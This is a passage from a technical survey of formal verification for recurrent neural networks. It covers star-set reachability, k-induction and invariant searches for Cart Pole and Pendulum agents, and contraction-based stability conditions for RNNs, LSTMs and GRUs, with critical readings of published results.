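On the small network, Tran and colleagues' exact method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps. Its running time depended heavily on the input. For one input vector, the star set never split and the proof took 0.02 seconds. For another, the number of star sets rose from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at twenty, growing by a factor of about 1.6 per step, and verification took 378 seconds.

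They ran the approximate method on the six larger networks with the same 25 inputs. The table gives the number of inputs proved at 20 steps, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Recurrent units | RnnVerify | Star sets, precise ranges | Star sets, estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0) | 23 (0.08) | 23 (0.05) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3) | 9 (91.7) | 6 (0.28) |
| 4 | 12 (150.8) | 25 (0.13) | 24 (0.05) |
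| 4 + 2 | 15 (14.1) | 18 (14.3) | 15 (0.33) |
| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6) | 21 (509.0) | 12 (0.43) |
| 8 | 2 (14.4) | 17 (10.6) | 9 (0.07) |

The four networks with at least four units in their first layer account for 1,900 queries across all horizons. In Tran and colleagues' full results, star sets with precise ranges proved 1,666 of these and RnnVerify proved 968. Their text gives 1,241 for RnnVerify, but the lower figure is close to the total of 969 in Jacoby and colleagues' own results.

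The task for star sets was also harder, because Tran and colleagues checked whether any other speaker could overtake the winner, while RnnVerify checks only the runner-up.

The paper's abstract describes the approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools, but this is true only of some networks. At 20 steps, it was over 1,000 times faster than RnnVerify on a network with one layer of four units, but nearly 200 times slower on one with two layers of four units when it used precise ranges. A star set gains 40 multipliers at every time step from the inputs alone, and more from each unstable ReLU, so its linear programs grow with the number of steps. With estimated ranges, the verifier skips most of this work and takes less than half a second, but it verifies fewer inputs.

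### Disputed proofs

Tran and colleagues question some of RnnVerify's results. Jacoby and colleagues had reported proving the small network robust on all 25 inputs at every horizon up to 20 steps, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of those inputs at 20 steps. Tran and colleagues also ran RnnVerify with an allowed change of 1 instead of 0.01, and it still reported all 25 inputs as robust.

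The 12 counterexamples alone do not refute RnnVerify. In one that Tran and colleagues describe, the output changes from speaker 1 to speaker 10. If speaker 10 was not the runner-up, RnnVerify's narrower claim, which covers only the runner-up, can still be true. On every query that RNSVerify, an exact method, finished, its answer agreed with RnnVerify's. The result for a change of 1 is much harder to reconcile with the narrower claim, because a change that large would normally let the runner-up overtake the winner for at least some inputs. A fault in the tool or in that test's setup seems more likely.

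RnnVerify's soundness also depends on Marabou, the feed-forward verifier that answers its queries. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), Marabou reported every property in a set of vision-transformer queries as proved in the 2023 verification competition, but these results were unsound because of a problem in its use of an external solver. Jacoby and colleagues also found a few cases where RnnVerify proved more inputs at a longer horizon than at a shorter one, which they traced to numerical instability in Marabou or in the solver that finds the slopes. Errors in a verifier can go unnoticed for years because it is harder to check a claim that no counterexample exists than to confirm a counterexample.

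### Beyond separate star sets

The exact star method stores each piece of the reachable set separately, so its memory use can grow very quickly. Zhang and Xu instead store all the pieces in one hybrid zonotope, which combines continuous multipliers with binary ones. Each unstable ReLU adds four continuous multipliers, one binary multiplier and three constraints, so the description grows only linearly with the number of unstable ReLUs. The exponential search is left until the end, when a mixed-integer solver decides whether the set intersects the bad region.

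For LSTMs, *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends star sets to the products between gates and other signals. The exact result of such a product is usually not a star set. For example, suppose (a, 1 − a) is multiplied entry by entry with (b, 1 − b), where a and b vary independently between 0 and 1. The result can be (1, 0) or (0, 1) but never their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which any star set containing both points must also contain. A star set can therefore only enclose the possible results, so the exactness of the ReLU method is lost.

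Verification with star sets and hybrid zonotopes also works only up to a fixed last time step. The leaky accumulator's reachable set keeps growing towards 2 but never reaches it. A verifier that computes one set after another therefore never finds a set that covers all the later ones, so it cannot prove the bound of 2 for unlimited time.

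## Proving that a pole-balancing agent is safe for unlimited time

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) looked for ways to prove that an agent will behave well indefinitely without computing a separate reachable set for each future step. Their first test case is Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The second is Pendulum, in which the agent must swing a pendulum up to the vertical.

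The Cart Pole agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so it needs memory to infer the speeds from earlier observations. As with the earlier pendulum controller, every proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

For Cart Pole, the question is whether the pole stays within a given angle, and the cart near the centre, at every future step. For Pendulum, it is whether every run eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is the top. No algorithm can answer all such questions, so each of the paper's three tools may return "unknown".

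### Finite paths and loops

The first tool uses the recursive mixed-integer program to search all paths up to a chosen length. If it finds a bad state at step 5, that refutes an "always" claim. If every path reaches the goal within, say, 12 steps, that proves an "eventually" claim. But a finite search cannot prove an "always" claim, because a bad state might occur after the last step it checks. It also cannot refute an "eventually" claim, because a path that hasn't reached the goal might still do so later.

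The second tool refutes "eventually" by finding a loop, a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, which the system can repeat forever. The whole state has to repeat, including the hidden state, because the network may act differently if the pendulum returns to the same position with a different hidden state.

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
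| "Always P" | An invariant in which P holds everywhere | A finite path to a state where P fails |
| "Eventually P" | A length within which every path reaches P | A loop, or an invariant, in which P never holds |

Hosseini and colleagues' printed loop-search algorithm has a gap. At each step t, it computes the set of states that paths can reach without having met the goal, and it reports a loop if two of these sets overlap. An overlap shows only that one path is in some state at, say, step 3 and a possibly different path is in the same state at step 7.

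For example, if the accumulator receives a constant input of 0.5 and starts anywhere between 0 and 1, its possible states are [0, 1] at the start and [0.5, 1.5] after one step. These sets overlap, so the test as printed would wrongly refute the claim that the state eventually reaches 3, which every path does within six steps. The repair is simple because the recursive program has separate variables for every time step, so the solver can instead look for a single path whose variables are equal at two steps.

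Even a correct loop search misses some failures. If the input to the leaky accumulator is always 1, its state rises towards 2 forever. The claim that it eventually reaches 2 is false, but the search finds no loop because no state ever repeats.

### Growing a set and shrinking a set

The third tool looks for an inductive invariant, which is what an "always" proof needs. Write e(S) for the set of all states that the system can reach in one step from a state in S. Hosseini and colleagues run two searches side by side:

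$$I_0 = \text{initial states}, \quad I_t = e(I_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad M_0 = \text{a large region}, \quad M_t = e(M_{t-1})$$

The first search starts from the initial states $I_0$ and computes $I_t$, the set of states reachable in $t$ steps, for increasing $t$. If $I_t$ contains a bad state, the property is false. If $I_t$ lies inside the union of $I_0$ to $I_{t-1}$, that union is an invariant. It is the smallest one, because every invariant must contain all the reachable states.

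The second search starts from a region that is too large and applies the step function until no bad states remain. If all states in $M_t$ are good, the property holds from step $t$ onward, since the system has spent $t$ steps inside the region by then. The first search covers the steps before $t$.

Suppose the leaky accumulator has to stay at or below 2.1, and the shrinking search starts from [0, 10]. Both searches produce intervals that begin at 0, with these upper ends:

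| Step | Grown from 0 | Shrunk from [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.969 | 2.125 |
| 7 | 1.984 | 2.0625 |

The grown interval gets larger at every step, so it never becomes an invariant and can't prove safety. The shrunk interval has an upper bound of 2 + 8/2ᵗ at step t, which first drops below 2.1 at step 7, where the search succeeds. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant, although [0, 2.1] is larger and is also an invariant.

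With a limit of exactly 2, neither search succeeds, even though the interval [0, 2] is an invariant that proves the limit. The upper end of the growing interval keeps rising but stays below 2, while the upper end of the shrinking interval keeps falling but stays above 2.

A less exact search, in which the verifier rounds each upper end up to the next whole number, produces the grown intervals [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 2] and ends at its third step. Program analysers often enlarge sets in this way to force a search to end, but an enlarged set may include bad states that the system can never reach.

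A mixed-integer solver can search $M_t$ for a bad state. Checking whether $I_t$ contains anything new is harder, because it means searching for a state that some path of length t reaches and no shorter path reaches. The "no shorter path" condition covers infinitely many paths, so the solver cannot treat the search as one ordinary program. Interval bounds make this check easy, since it only requires comparing two boxes, but the algorithm then has to answer "unknown" where it would otherwise report a violation.

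### The region that the shrinking search needs

The shrinking search has to start from a region that is bounded, at least in the quantities that the property limits. If the search for the leaky accumulator started from [0, ∞), every later set would also be [0, ∞).

The system must also be unable to leave the region. The interval [0, 10] meets this condition, because the largest next state is 0.5·10 + 1 = 6. The interval [0, 1] does not, and using it gives a false proof. Every state in [0, 1] is below 1.2, so the search would immediately report that the state stays below 1.2, but two inputs of 1 bring it to 1.5.

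The shrinking search must therefore start from a loose invariant to find a tight one. It cannot start for the accumulator, which has no bounded invariant.

For Cart Pole, the paper gives a position range of −4.8 to 4.8 and an angle range of −2π/15 to 2π/15 (±24 degrees). Physics alone does not keep the system inside these ranges, because a cart at the edge that is moving outward will cross it. The model has to rule this out, for example by cutting values off at the edge, and the proof applies only where that assumption holds. The speeds also need bounds, as does the hidden state, because ReLU has no upper limit.

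### Cart Pole and Pendulum results

Hosseini and colleagues trained three policies for Cart Pole. The pole starts upright with the cart at the centre. The property to verify is that the pole's angle never exceeds ε and the cart stays within 1 of the centre. They capped the search depth at 9 and each run at 10,000 seconds.

| Recurrent units | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
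| 16 | refuted, depth 2, 2.7 s | refuted, depth 1, 2.3 s | refuted, depth 1, 2.0 s | refuted, depth 1, 2.3 s |
| 32 | proved by growing, depth 3, 41.3 s | timeout at depth 9 | stopped at depth 8, 7,571.2 s | timeout at depth 9 |
| 16 + 16 | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 9.8 s | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 5.3 s | proved by shrinking, depth 1, 9.3 s | proved by growing, depth 2, 11.7 s |

The two-layer policy satisfied every limit, and the 16-unit policy satisfied none. The two-layer policy was far easier to verify than the 32-unit policy, which has the same number of units, so size alone doesn't explain the running times.

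The entries for the 32-unit policy contradict each other. The run for π/20 stopped before the maximum depth without finding an invariant, which happens only when the algorithm finds a violation. But a pole that never tilts beyond π/40 never tilts beyond π/20 either, so this violation and the proof for π/40 cannot both be right. The timeouts also conflict with the proof, because the growing search uses ε only to check for violations, so a set that closes at depth 3 for the strictest limit also closes at depth 3 for the others. The safest reading is that this policy's behaviour is unsettled.

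The depths of 1 are also puzzling. A step in the usual Cart Pole simulator lasts a fiftieth of a second. That is too short to bring a cart from position 4.8 to within 1 of the centre, as a shrinking proof over the full range would require, or to tip a resting pole by π/10 (18 degrees). The experiments must have used a smaller region, a longer time step or starting states that were already moving fast, and each of these changes what the proofs mean. The printed property also limits the angle on only one side, so read literally it would allow the pole to fall the other way.

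In Pendulum, the agent observes the position of the free end and applies a torque between −2 and 2. The starting position is uncertain. The table gives the running time in seconds and the depth at which each search ended, up to a maximum of 20.

| Recurrent units | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 (depth 15) | 32 (depth 13) | 86 (depth 19) | 183 (depth 20) |
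| 20 | 2,156 (depth 19) | 6,903 (depth 20) | 5,314 (depth 20) | 6,012 (depth 20) |
| 10 + 10 | 8,626 (depth 18) | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the 10-unit policy as the worst of the three. Three of its searches ended early, which means they produced an answer, presumably a refutation each time. Searches for the other two policies ended early only at ε = 0.15, and those were more likely proofs that every run gets that close to the top. A refutation at depth 18 or 19 should also have refuted the harder targets at the same depth, because a loop that stays more than 0.15 below the top also stays more than 0.10 below it. Searches that ran to depth 20 may have ended without an answer, and those that timed out certainly did.

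Interval bounds alone settled none of the Pendulum questions. Doubling the number of units from 10 to 20 made the search at depth 20 about 33 times slower for ε = 0.01. That is a large slowdown for a task in which the agent observes only two numbers, and a depth of 20 is short for an "eventually" claim about a pendulum that may need several swings.

### Assuming the property for several steps

A verifier can also test whether the safe region is itself invariant, without searching for another set. Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed an early version of this test in 2023. Their algorithm computes every action that the network could choose after any sequence of observations from the safe region, then checks that none of these actions leads out of the region from any state in it. Passing the check is a valid proof of safety, but the check pairs each of these actions with every state, including states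 where the agent would never choose that action. An agent that sometimes pushes left and sometimes right would pass only if the pole stayed up under any sequence of left and right pushes.

Keeping each state paired with its own next state gives ordinary induction, the one-step check that showed [0, 2] to be an invariant for the leaky accumulator. It proves the limit of 2, which neither set search could prove.

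Ordinary induction fails when the property mentions only part of the state. Take two neurons that start at 0 and receive an input x between 0 and 0.5:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + x)$$

We want to prove that a never exceeds 1. Assuming a ≤ 1 at one step doesn't constrain b, so b could be 5, which would make the next value of a 5. The state with b = 5 is unreachable, but the check doesn't exclude it.

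If a ≤ 1 at steps t and t + 1, then b at step t + 1 is at most 0.5·1 + 0.5 = 1, because it is computed from a at step t. The value of a at step t + 2 is ReLU of that b, so it is also at most 1. The first two values of a are both 0, so by induction the property holds forever.

This method is k-induction, here with k = 2. In general it has two parts:

1. The base case checks that the property holds at the first k steps from the initial state.
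2. The induction step checks that no path of k + 1 states, starting from any state at all, satisfies the property k times and then violates it.

Both parts involve a bounded number of steps, so a verifier can check them by unrolling the network over k steps. For a ReLU network, the answers can be exact. A larger k excludes more unreachable states, because each state considered must follow a chain of k − 1 states that also satisfy the property. In the example, b could be 5 only if a had earlier been at least 9.

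One could also prove the example with k = 1 by adding the claim that b ≤ 1, but with k = 2 nobody has to come up with a limit for b. Both set searches fail on this network for the same reason as before, which is that a can approach 1 but never reaches it.

The shrinking search is closely related to k-induction. It shows that every state k steps after any state in the region is good, without assuming that the states in between were good. Whenever the search succeeds, k-induction restricted to the same region succeeds with the same k. The extra assumption in k-induction can greatly reduce the number of steps. For the leaky accumulator and the limit 2.1, shrinking takes seven steps and induction takes one.

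### A true property that no k can prove

Increasing k does not always help. Two other neurons again start at 0, this time without any input:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$$

Both neurons stay at 0 forever, so b ≤ 1 is true. To test it with k = 4, the verifier looks for a path that satisfies b ≤ 1 four times and then violates it. It finds one that starts at a = 0.25 and b = 0.25, where a keeps its value and b goes through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. For any other k, starting both neurons at 1/k also gives a path that satisfies the bound k times and then violates it. These paths are spurious because a is always 0 in a real run, but k-induction cannot rule them out at any depth.

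For systems with finitely many states, a standard remedy is to require the k + 1 states on the path to be different. A path in such a system can visit only finitely many different states, so some k is always large enough to prove or refute the property. This does not help here, because b takes a new value at every step.

The proof succeeds once we add the claim that a ≤ 0. If a ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) is 0, so a ≤ 0 still holds at the next step. If also b ≤ 1, then a + b is at most 1, and so is the next value of b. Induction with k = 1 therefore proves the two claims together.

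The growing search proves this example without any such hint. It starts from the single state (0, 0), finds that the next state is the same, and stops after one step. It succeeds because it considers only reachable states, while k-induction starts from any state. K-induction did better on the previous example because the reachable states there keep gradually increasing. Running both methods in parallel is sensible and takes at most twice the computation of the faster one.

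### Invariants with sloping sides

The missing fact may also be a relation between neurons. The 45-degree rotation from the section on LSTM classifiers is a simple example. It pushes the corners of a box outside, so no box around the origin is an invariant, unless it is the single point 0. But write u and v for the two entries of the state and consider the octagon

$$|u| \le 1, \quad |v| \le 1, \quad |u+v| \le \sqrt2, \quad |u-v| \le \sqrt2$$

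The rotation maps this octagon onto itself, so a state that starts inside never leaves. An octagon is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides that can slope in any direction.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) applied polytopes to networks from neuroscience in *Verification of recurrent neural networks for cognitive tasks via reachability analysis*. Researchers train these networks on the decision-making tasks that humans and animals perform in experiments, then compare the networks with the subjects. The team formally defined properties for one popular task and adapted three known techniques to check them.

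Polytope propagation pushes a polytope of states through the network and splits it at unstable ReLUs, much as the exact star-set method does. Invariant detection checks whether further steps add any new states. Once they don't, the pieces found so far cover all future steps. The third technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts from a coarse description of the system. If the coarse version reaches a bad state, the verifier checks whether the real network can do the same. If not, the verifier refines the description just enough to exclude that path and tries again.

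Zhang and colleagues report that these techniques solved classes of benchmark problems that challenged the best verification tools of the time. Networks in this field are attractive targets because they are usually trained to explain a behaviour, so a proved invariant could interest neuroscientists as well as verifiers. But exact polytope propagation has the same weakness as the growing search and may never close.

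### k-induction for policies that see a window of the past

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to controllers for computer networks. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between searching for a violation within k steps and trying k-induction, increasing k until one of them succeeds or time runs out. An earlier version could only search for violations, so it could not prove properties of systems that run indefinitely.

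The policies have no hidden state. Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, is a feed-forward network with one layer of 48 ReLUs. Its 30 inputs are three measurements for each of its last ten decisions, and the oldest measurements drop out as new ones arrive. Its only memory is therefore the ten steps in its input.

This window makes k-induction easier. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten entries, so the verifier can require the copies of the network to agree on the shared entries, which rules out many impossible paths. Amir and colleagues also let Aurora start from any state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. Every state is therefore reachable, so the spurious starting points in the two-neuron example cannot occur.

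The two properties they proved for Aurora are "eventually" properties. For these, the verifier looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which the desired event does not happen. If there are none, the event happens at least once in every k steps.

- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

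These proofs are stronger than an "eventually" guarantee because they limit the wait to fewer than two steps in one case and fewer than five in the other. The five-step proof takes longer because it needs five copies of the network, with 240 ReLUs in total, although the solver's time also depends on the property.

The third proof concerns Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video. Its window covers eight downloads. Amir and colleagues proved that when downloads are slow and the viewer's buffer is small, Pensieve lowers the resolution before the video ends. The proof used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. It assumes that each piece holds four seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

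When a property is false as stated, whiRL 2.0 looks for the strongest version that is true. For example, Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions, but the earlier version of the tool had found cases where it does. whiRL 2.0 runs a binary search on the size of the cut, using the verifier at each step to check whether a cut that large is possible. Within seconds, it finds a limit that Aurora never exceeds. Amir and colleagues call the method semi-automated because the user has to choose which quantity to search over.

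The same approach would be harder to apply to a recurrent controller. Ten steps after any starting state, Aurora's window contains only measurements taken since then. A hidden state can still depend on its starting value after any number of steps, and neuron a in the two-neuron example keeps a wrong starting value forever. Whether k-induction works for a recurrent network depends partly on how quickly the effect of the starting hidden state fades.

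## Contraction: certifying networks that forget their past

For some recurrent networks, one inequality about a single time step proves that the effect of the starting hidden state fades, and how fast. Write F(h, x) for the next hidden state when the current one is h and the input is x. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network stable if some number λ below 1 satisfies

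$$\|F(h,x) - F(g,x)\| \;\le\; \lambda\,\|h-g\|$$

for all states h and g and every input x, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Control theorists call this property contraction, and λ is its rate.

Start two copies of the network in states $h_0$ and $g_0$ and feed them the same inputs. The first step multiplies their distance by at most λ, the second step does so again, and after k steps

$$\|h_k - g_k\| \;\le\; \lambda^k\,\|h_0-g_0\|$$

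ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the leaky accumulator contracts with rate 0.5. Two copies that start at 0 and 10 and receive the same inputs differ by at most 10/2¹⁰, or about 0.01, after ten steps. The non-leaky accumulator does not contract, because two copies that start at 0 and 10 stay 10 apart forever when every input is 0.

### An invariant ball for bounded inputs

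Contraction also limits the hidden state itself. Let c be the greatest length of F(0, x) over all allowed inputs. Then

$$\|F(h,x)\| \;\le\; \|F(h,x)-F(0,x)\| + \|F(0,x)\| \;\le\; \lambda\|h\| + c$$

If ‖h‖ is at most r = c/(1 − λ), the right-hand side is at most λr + c = r. The ball of radius r around 0 is therefore an inductive invariant for a network that starts at 0. For a state outside the ball, ‖h‖ − r is multiplied by at most λ at each step, so the state approaches the ball.

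For the leaky accumulator, c is 1 and r is 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. Centring the interval on 1 instead of 0 makes it tighter. An input of 0.5 maps the state 1 to itself, and other allowed inputs move it by at most 0.5. The same argument then gives a radius of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 and the interval [0, 2], which is the invariant from the first section.

The same reasoning covers small changes to the input, as in speaker recognition. Suppose that changing an input by ε moves the next state by at most Lε. If two runs start in the same state and their inputs differ by at most ε at every step, their states stay within Lε/(1 − λ) of each other, however long they run. For the leaky accumulator with ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.02. Without the leak, the two runs can drift apart by another 0.01 at each step.

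In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) note that no single sensitivity bound covers all horizons if a network keeps amplifying small disturbances. They unroll the network and bound its sensitivity for a fixed number of steps. On networks that predict water levels in tanks, their bound exceeded the highest sensitivity found by sampling and search by about 1% for short sequences and about 30% for long ones.

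All these bounds compare runs with equal or nearly equal inputs. In a closed loop, each input depends on the previous action, so two runs that start in different states may keep receiving different inputs, and an agent with a contracting network can still let the pole fall. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers made of an observer, which estimates the machine's full state from its sensors, and a feedback rule, which acts on the estimate. It proves that the whole loop converges exponentially to an equilibrium if the observer contracts and the machine contracts when the rule acts on the true state. The Cart Pole policy combines estimation and control in one trained network, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

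### Testing the recurrent matrix

In the plain network $h_t = \varphi(W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b)$ with ReLU or tanh, only the recurrent matrix H can increase the distance between two hidden states, because the activation function never does. The norm ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which H lengthens a vector, so the network contracts if ‖H‖ is below 1.

This test rejects many networks that do forget. Consider

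$$H = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its norm is 2.12, because a difference of 1 in the second unit causes a difference of 2 in the first. But the first unit never affects the second, so both differences soon fade. We can account for this by measuring the units on different scales. If u and v are the differences in the two units, the weighted length $\sqrt{u^2 + 100v^2}$ shrinks to at most 0.61 of its value at every step. In general, the network contracts if some diagonal matrix D with positive entries satisfies

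$$\|D H D^{-1}\| < 1$$

The argument works because the activation function acts on each unit separately, so it cannot increase any term in the weighted sum. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) reports that, for continuous-time networks, diagonal weights admit a much larger set of matrices than the plain norm does.

The limit of 1 cannot be raised, as *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) shows with a family of matrices whose best weighted norm can be arbitrarily close to 1 and whose networks can still fail to forget their past. One such matrix is [[0, 10], [−0.001, 1.01]], whose best weighted norm is about 1.02.

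Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, show which networks the test misses. For activation functions with slopes between −1 and 1, their matrix inequality has a solution exactly when some diagonal weighting passes the test. ReLU and tanh also never decrease, and a second inequality uses this to accept more matrices. One example is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & -0.56\\ 0.56 & -0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

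Reversing the signs in the second row leaves every diagonally weighted norm unchanged but gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of 1.46, so no diagonal weighting can bring the norm below 1.46. Yet a ReLU network with the original matrix contracts at a rate of about 0.94 if we measure the difference $(u, v)$ between two states by $\sqrt{0.95u^2 - 1.1uv + 0.95v^2}$.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

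The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In a linear network, the starting state fades exactly when the spectral radius of H is below 1. It is tempting to use the same test for other networks, but it fails for

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.56 and −0.36, so the spectral radius is about 0.56. With ReLU, the two units follow

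$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.2u - v + x_1), \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v + x_2)$$

If $x_2$ is negative enough, v stays at 0. The first unit then follows u' = 1.2u + $x_1$ while it is active, so the distance between two different values of u grows by 20% each step.

With constant inputs $x_1 = -0.2$ and $x_2 = -10$ and v starting at 0, u stays at 1 if it starts there. If u starts at 1.01 instead, it reaches 1.38 after 20 steps and 14.5 after 40. By then it is large enough to switch the second unit on, and the state settles at u = 16 and v = 3. A difference of 0.01 in the starting value of u therefore changes the final state, although both runs receive the same inputs.

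The eigenvalues describe the network only while both units are active. When ReLU switches a unit off, it removes a row of the matrix, which here leaves only the weight 1.2. A weighted norm covers this case because removing rows cannot increase the norm. Diagonal weights leave the entry 1.2 unchanged, so the norm is at least 1.2 and this matrix correctly fails the test.

Researchers encountered this problem in echo state networks, which keep random recurrent weights and train only the output layer. *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, a spectral radius close to 1. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* uses analytical examples to show that a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee forgetting. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) adds that a radius below 1 is not necessary either when the inputs are non-zero. For instance, a ReLU unit with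 a recurrent weight of 1.2 forgets its past whenever an input is negative enough to reset it to 0.

### Conditions on the gates of LSTMs and GRUs

An LSTM has no single recurrent matrix to test, so control researchers have derived conditions on its gates for two forms of stability. A network is input-to-state stable if the size of its state is at most a term that depends on the starting state and fades to zero, plus a term that depends on the largest input. This keeps the state bounded, but it doesn't guarantee that two runs with the same inputs merge. Incremental input-to-state stability does guarantee this, because it bounds the distance between two runs by a fading term that depends on the distance between their starting states, plus a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. Contraction implies incremental input-to-state stability, with the fading term $\lambda^k\|h_0-g_0\|$.

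Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, start from the largest value that each gate can take. For the forget gate this is at most

$$\bar\sigma_f = \sigma\big(\|[\,W_f x_{\max}\;\; U_f\;\; b_f\,]\|_\infty\big)$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the largest allowed input and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The bounds $\bar\sigma_i$ and $\bar\sigma_o$ for the other gates have the same form, and $\bar\sigma_c$, with tanh in place of σ, bounds the candidate. Each cell state entry is at most $\bar\sigma_f$ times its old size plus $\bar\sigma_i\bar\sigma_c$, so the argument for the invariant ball gives the limit

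$$\bar c = \frac{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_c}{1-\bar\sigma_f}$$

The LSTM is input-to-state stable if

$$\bar\sigma_f + \bar\sigma_o\,\bar\sigma_i\,\|U_c\| < 1$$

If the forget gate is at most 0.9 and the other two gates are at most 0.6, the norm of the candidate's recurrent weights, $\|U_c\|$, must be below 0.28. Lowering the forget gate's bound to 0.7 raises this limit to 0.83.

The incremental form needs two inequalities:

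$$\bar\sigma_f + \alpha\,\bar\sigma_o + \tfrac14(1-\bar\sigma_f)\tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| < 1, \qquad \tfrac14\,\bar\sigma_f\tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| < 1$$

$$\text{with}\quad \alpha = \tfrac14\|U_f\|\,\bar c + \bar\sigma_i\|U_c\| + \tfrac14\|U_i\|\,\bar\sigma_c$$

The three parts of α bound how strongly a difference in the old hidden state affects the new cell state through the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate. The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of the sigmoid.

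A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state. Its update is

$$h' = z\odot h + (1-z)\odot\tanh\big(W_r x + U_r(f\odot h) + b_r\big)$$

where the gates z and f depend on x and h as in an LSTM. Each new entry is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1, so the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is an inductive invariant whatever the weights are. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove input-to-state stability if $\|U_r\|_\infty\,\bar\sigma_f < 1$. For a GRU that starts inside the box, the incremental form holds if

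$$\|U_r\|_\infty\Big(\tfrac14\|U_f\|_\infty + \bar\sigma_f\Big) \;<\; 1 - \tfrac14\,\frac{1+\bar\varphi_r}{1-\bar\sigma_z}\,\|U_z\|_\infty$$

where $\bar\varphi_r$ is the bound on the tanh term.

They tested this condition on a simulated system of four water tanks fed by two pumps. They trained a GRU with three layers of seven units to predict the levels of two of the tanks, once with a penalty for violating the inequality and once without it.

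| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on test data | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Left side minus right side | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

The certified network was almost as accurate but took longer to train. The effect of the tanks' starting levels fades over time, which Bonassi and colleagues checked with 2,000 random simulations, so the task suited the constraint. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so the other network's value above 3,000 does not show that it is unstable.

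These conditions can be very loose because they combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, suppose the weights and inputs contribute between −1 and 1 to a forget gate with a bias of −3. The gate never exceeds σ(−2), or 0.12, but the formula uses the absolute value of the bias and gives a bound of σ(4), or 0.98. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, keep the sign of the bias, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.5. They also use the gate bounds to shrink the range of the hidden state, recompute the gate bounds from the smaller range, and repeat. After 20 rounds, all 20 of their randomly initialised LSTMs passed the incremental test.

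Stability alone may not prove a safety property. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM with five cells to model a chemical reactor and enforced an input-to-state stability condition. This guarantees a bounded reachable set, but they thought the bound might be too loose for a safety check, so they sampled 2,964 random runs of 2,000 steps and took the largest output as the limit. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 1% of runs from the same distribution exceed it.

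### Replacing a stable network with its last k steps

Miller and Hardt use contraction to replace a recurrent network with a feed-forward one. Their truncated network starts from a state of 0 at time t − k and reads only the last k inputs. The full network's state at time t − k lies in the invariant ball of radius r, so the two states are at most r apart there and at most λᵏr apart at time t. The difference is therefore at most ε if

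$$k \;\ge\; \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

For the leaky accumulator, r is 2, so eight steps are enough to reach an error of 0.01. With a rate of 0.99 and c = 1, r is 100 and reaching the same error takes 917 steps.

A verifier can use this to turn an unbounded question into a bounded one. It unrolls the network for k steps and checks each step against a limit that is stricter by λᵏr, which covers every horizon. In three steps the leaky accumulator can reach 1.75, and earlier inputs can add at most 0.5³·2 = 0.25, which again gives the limit of 2.

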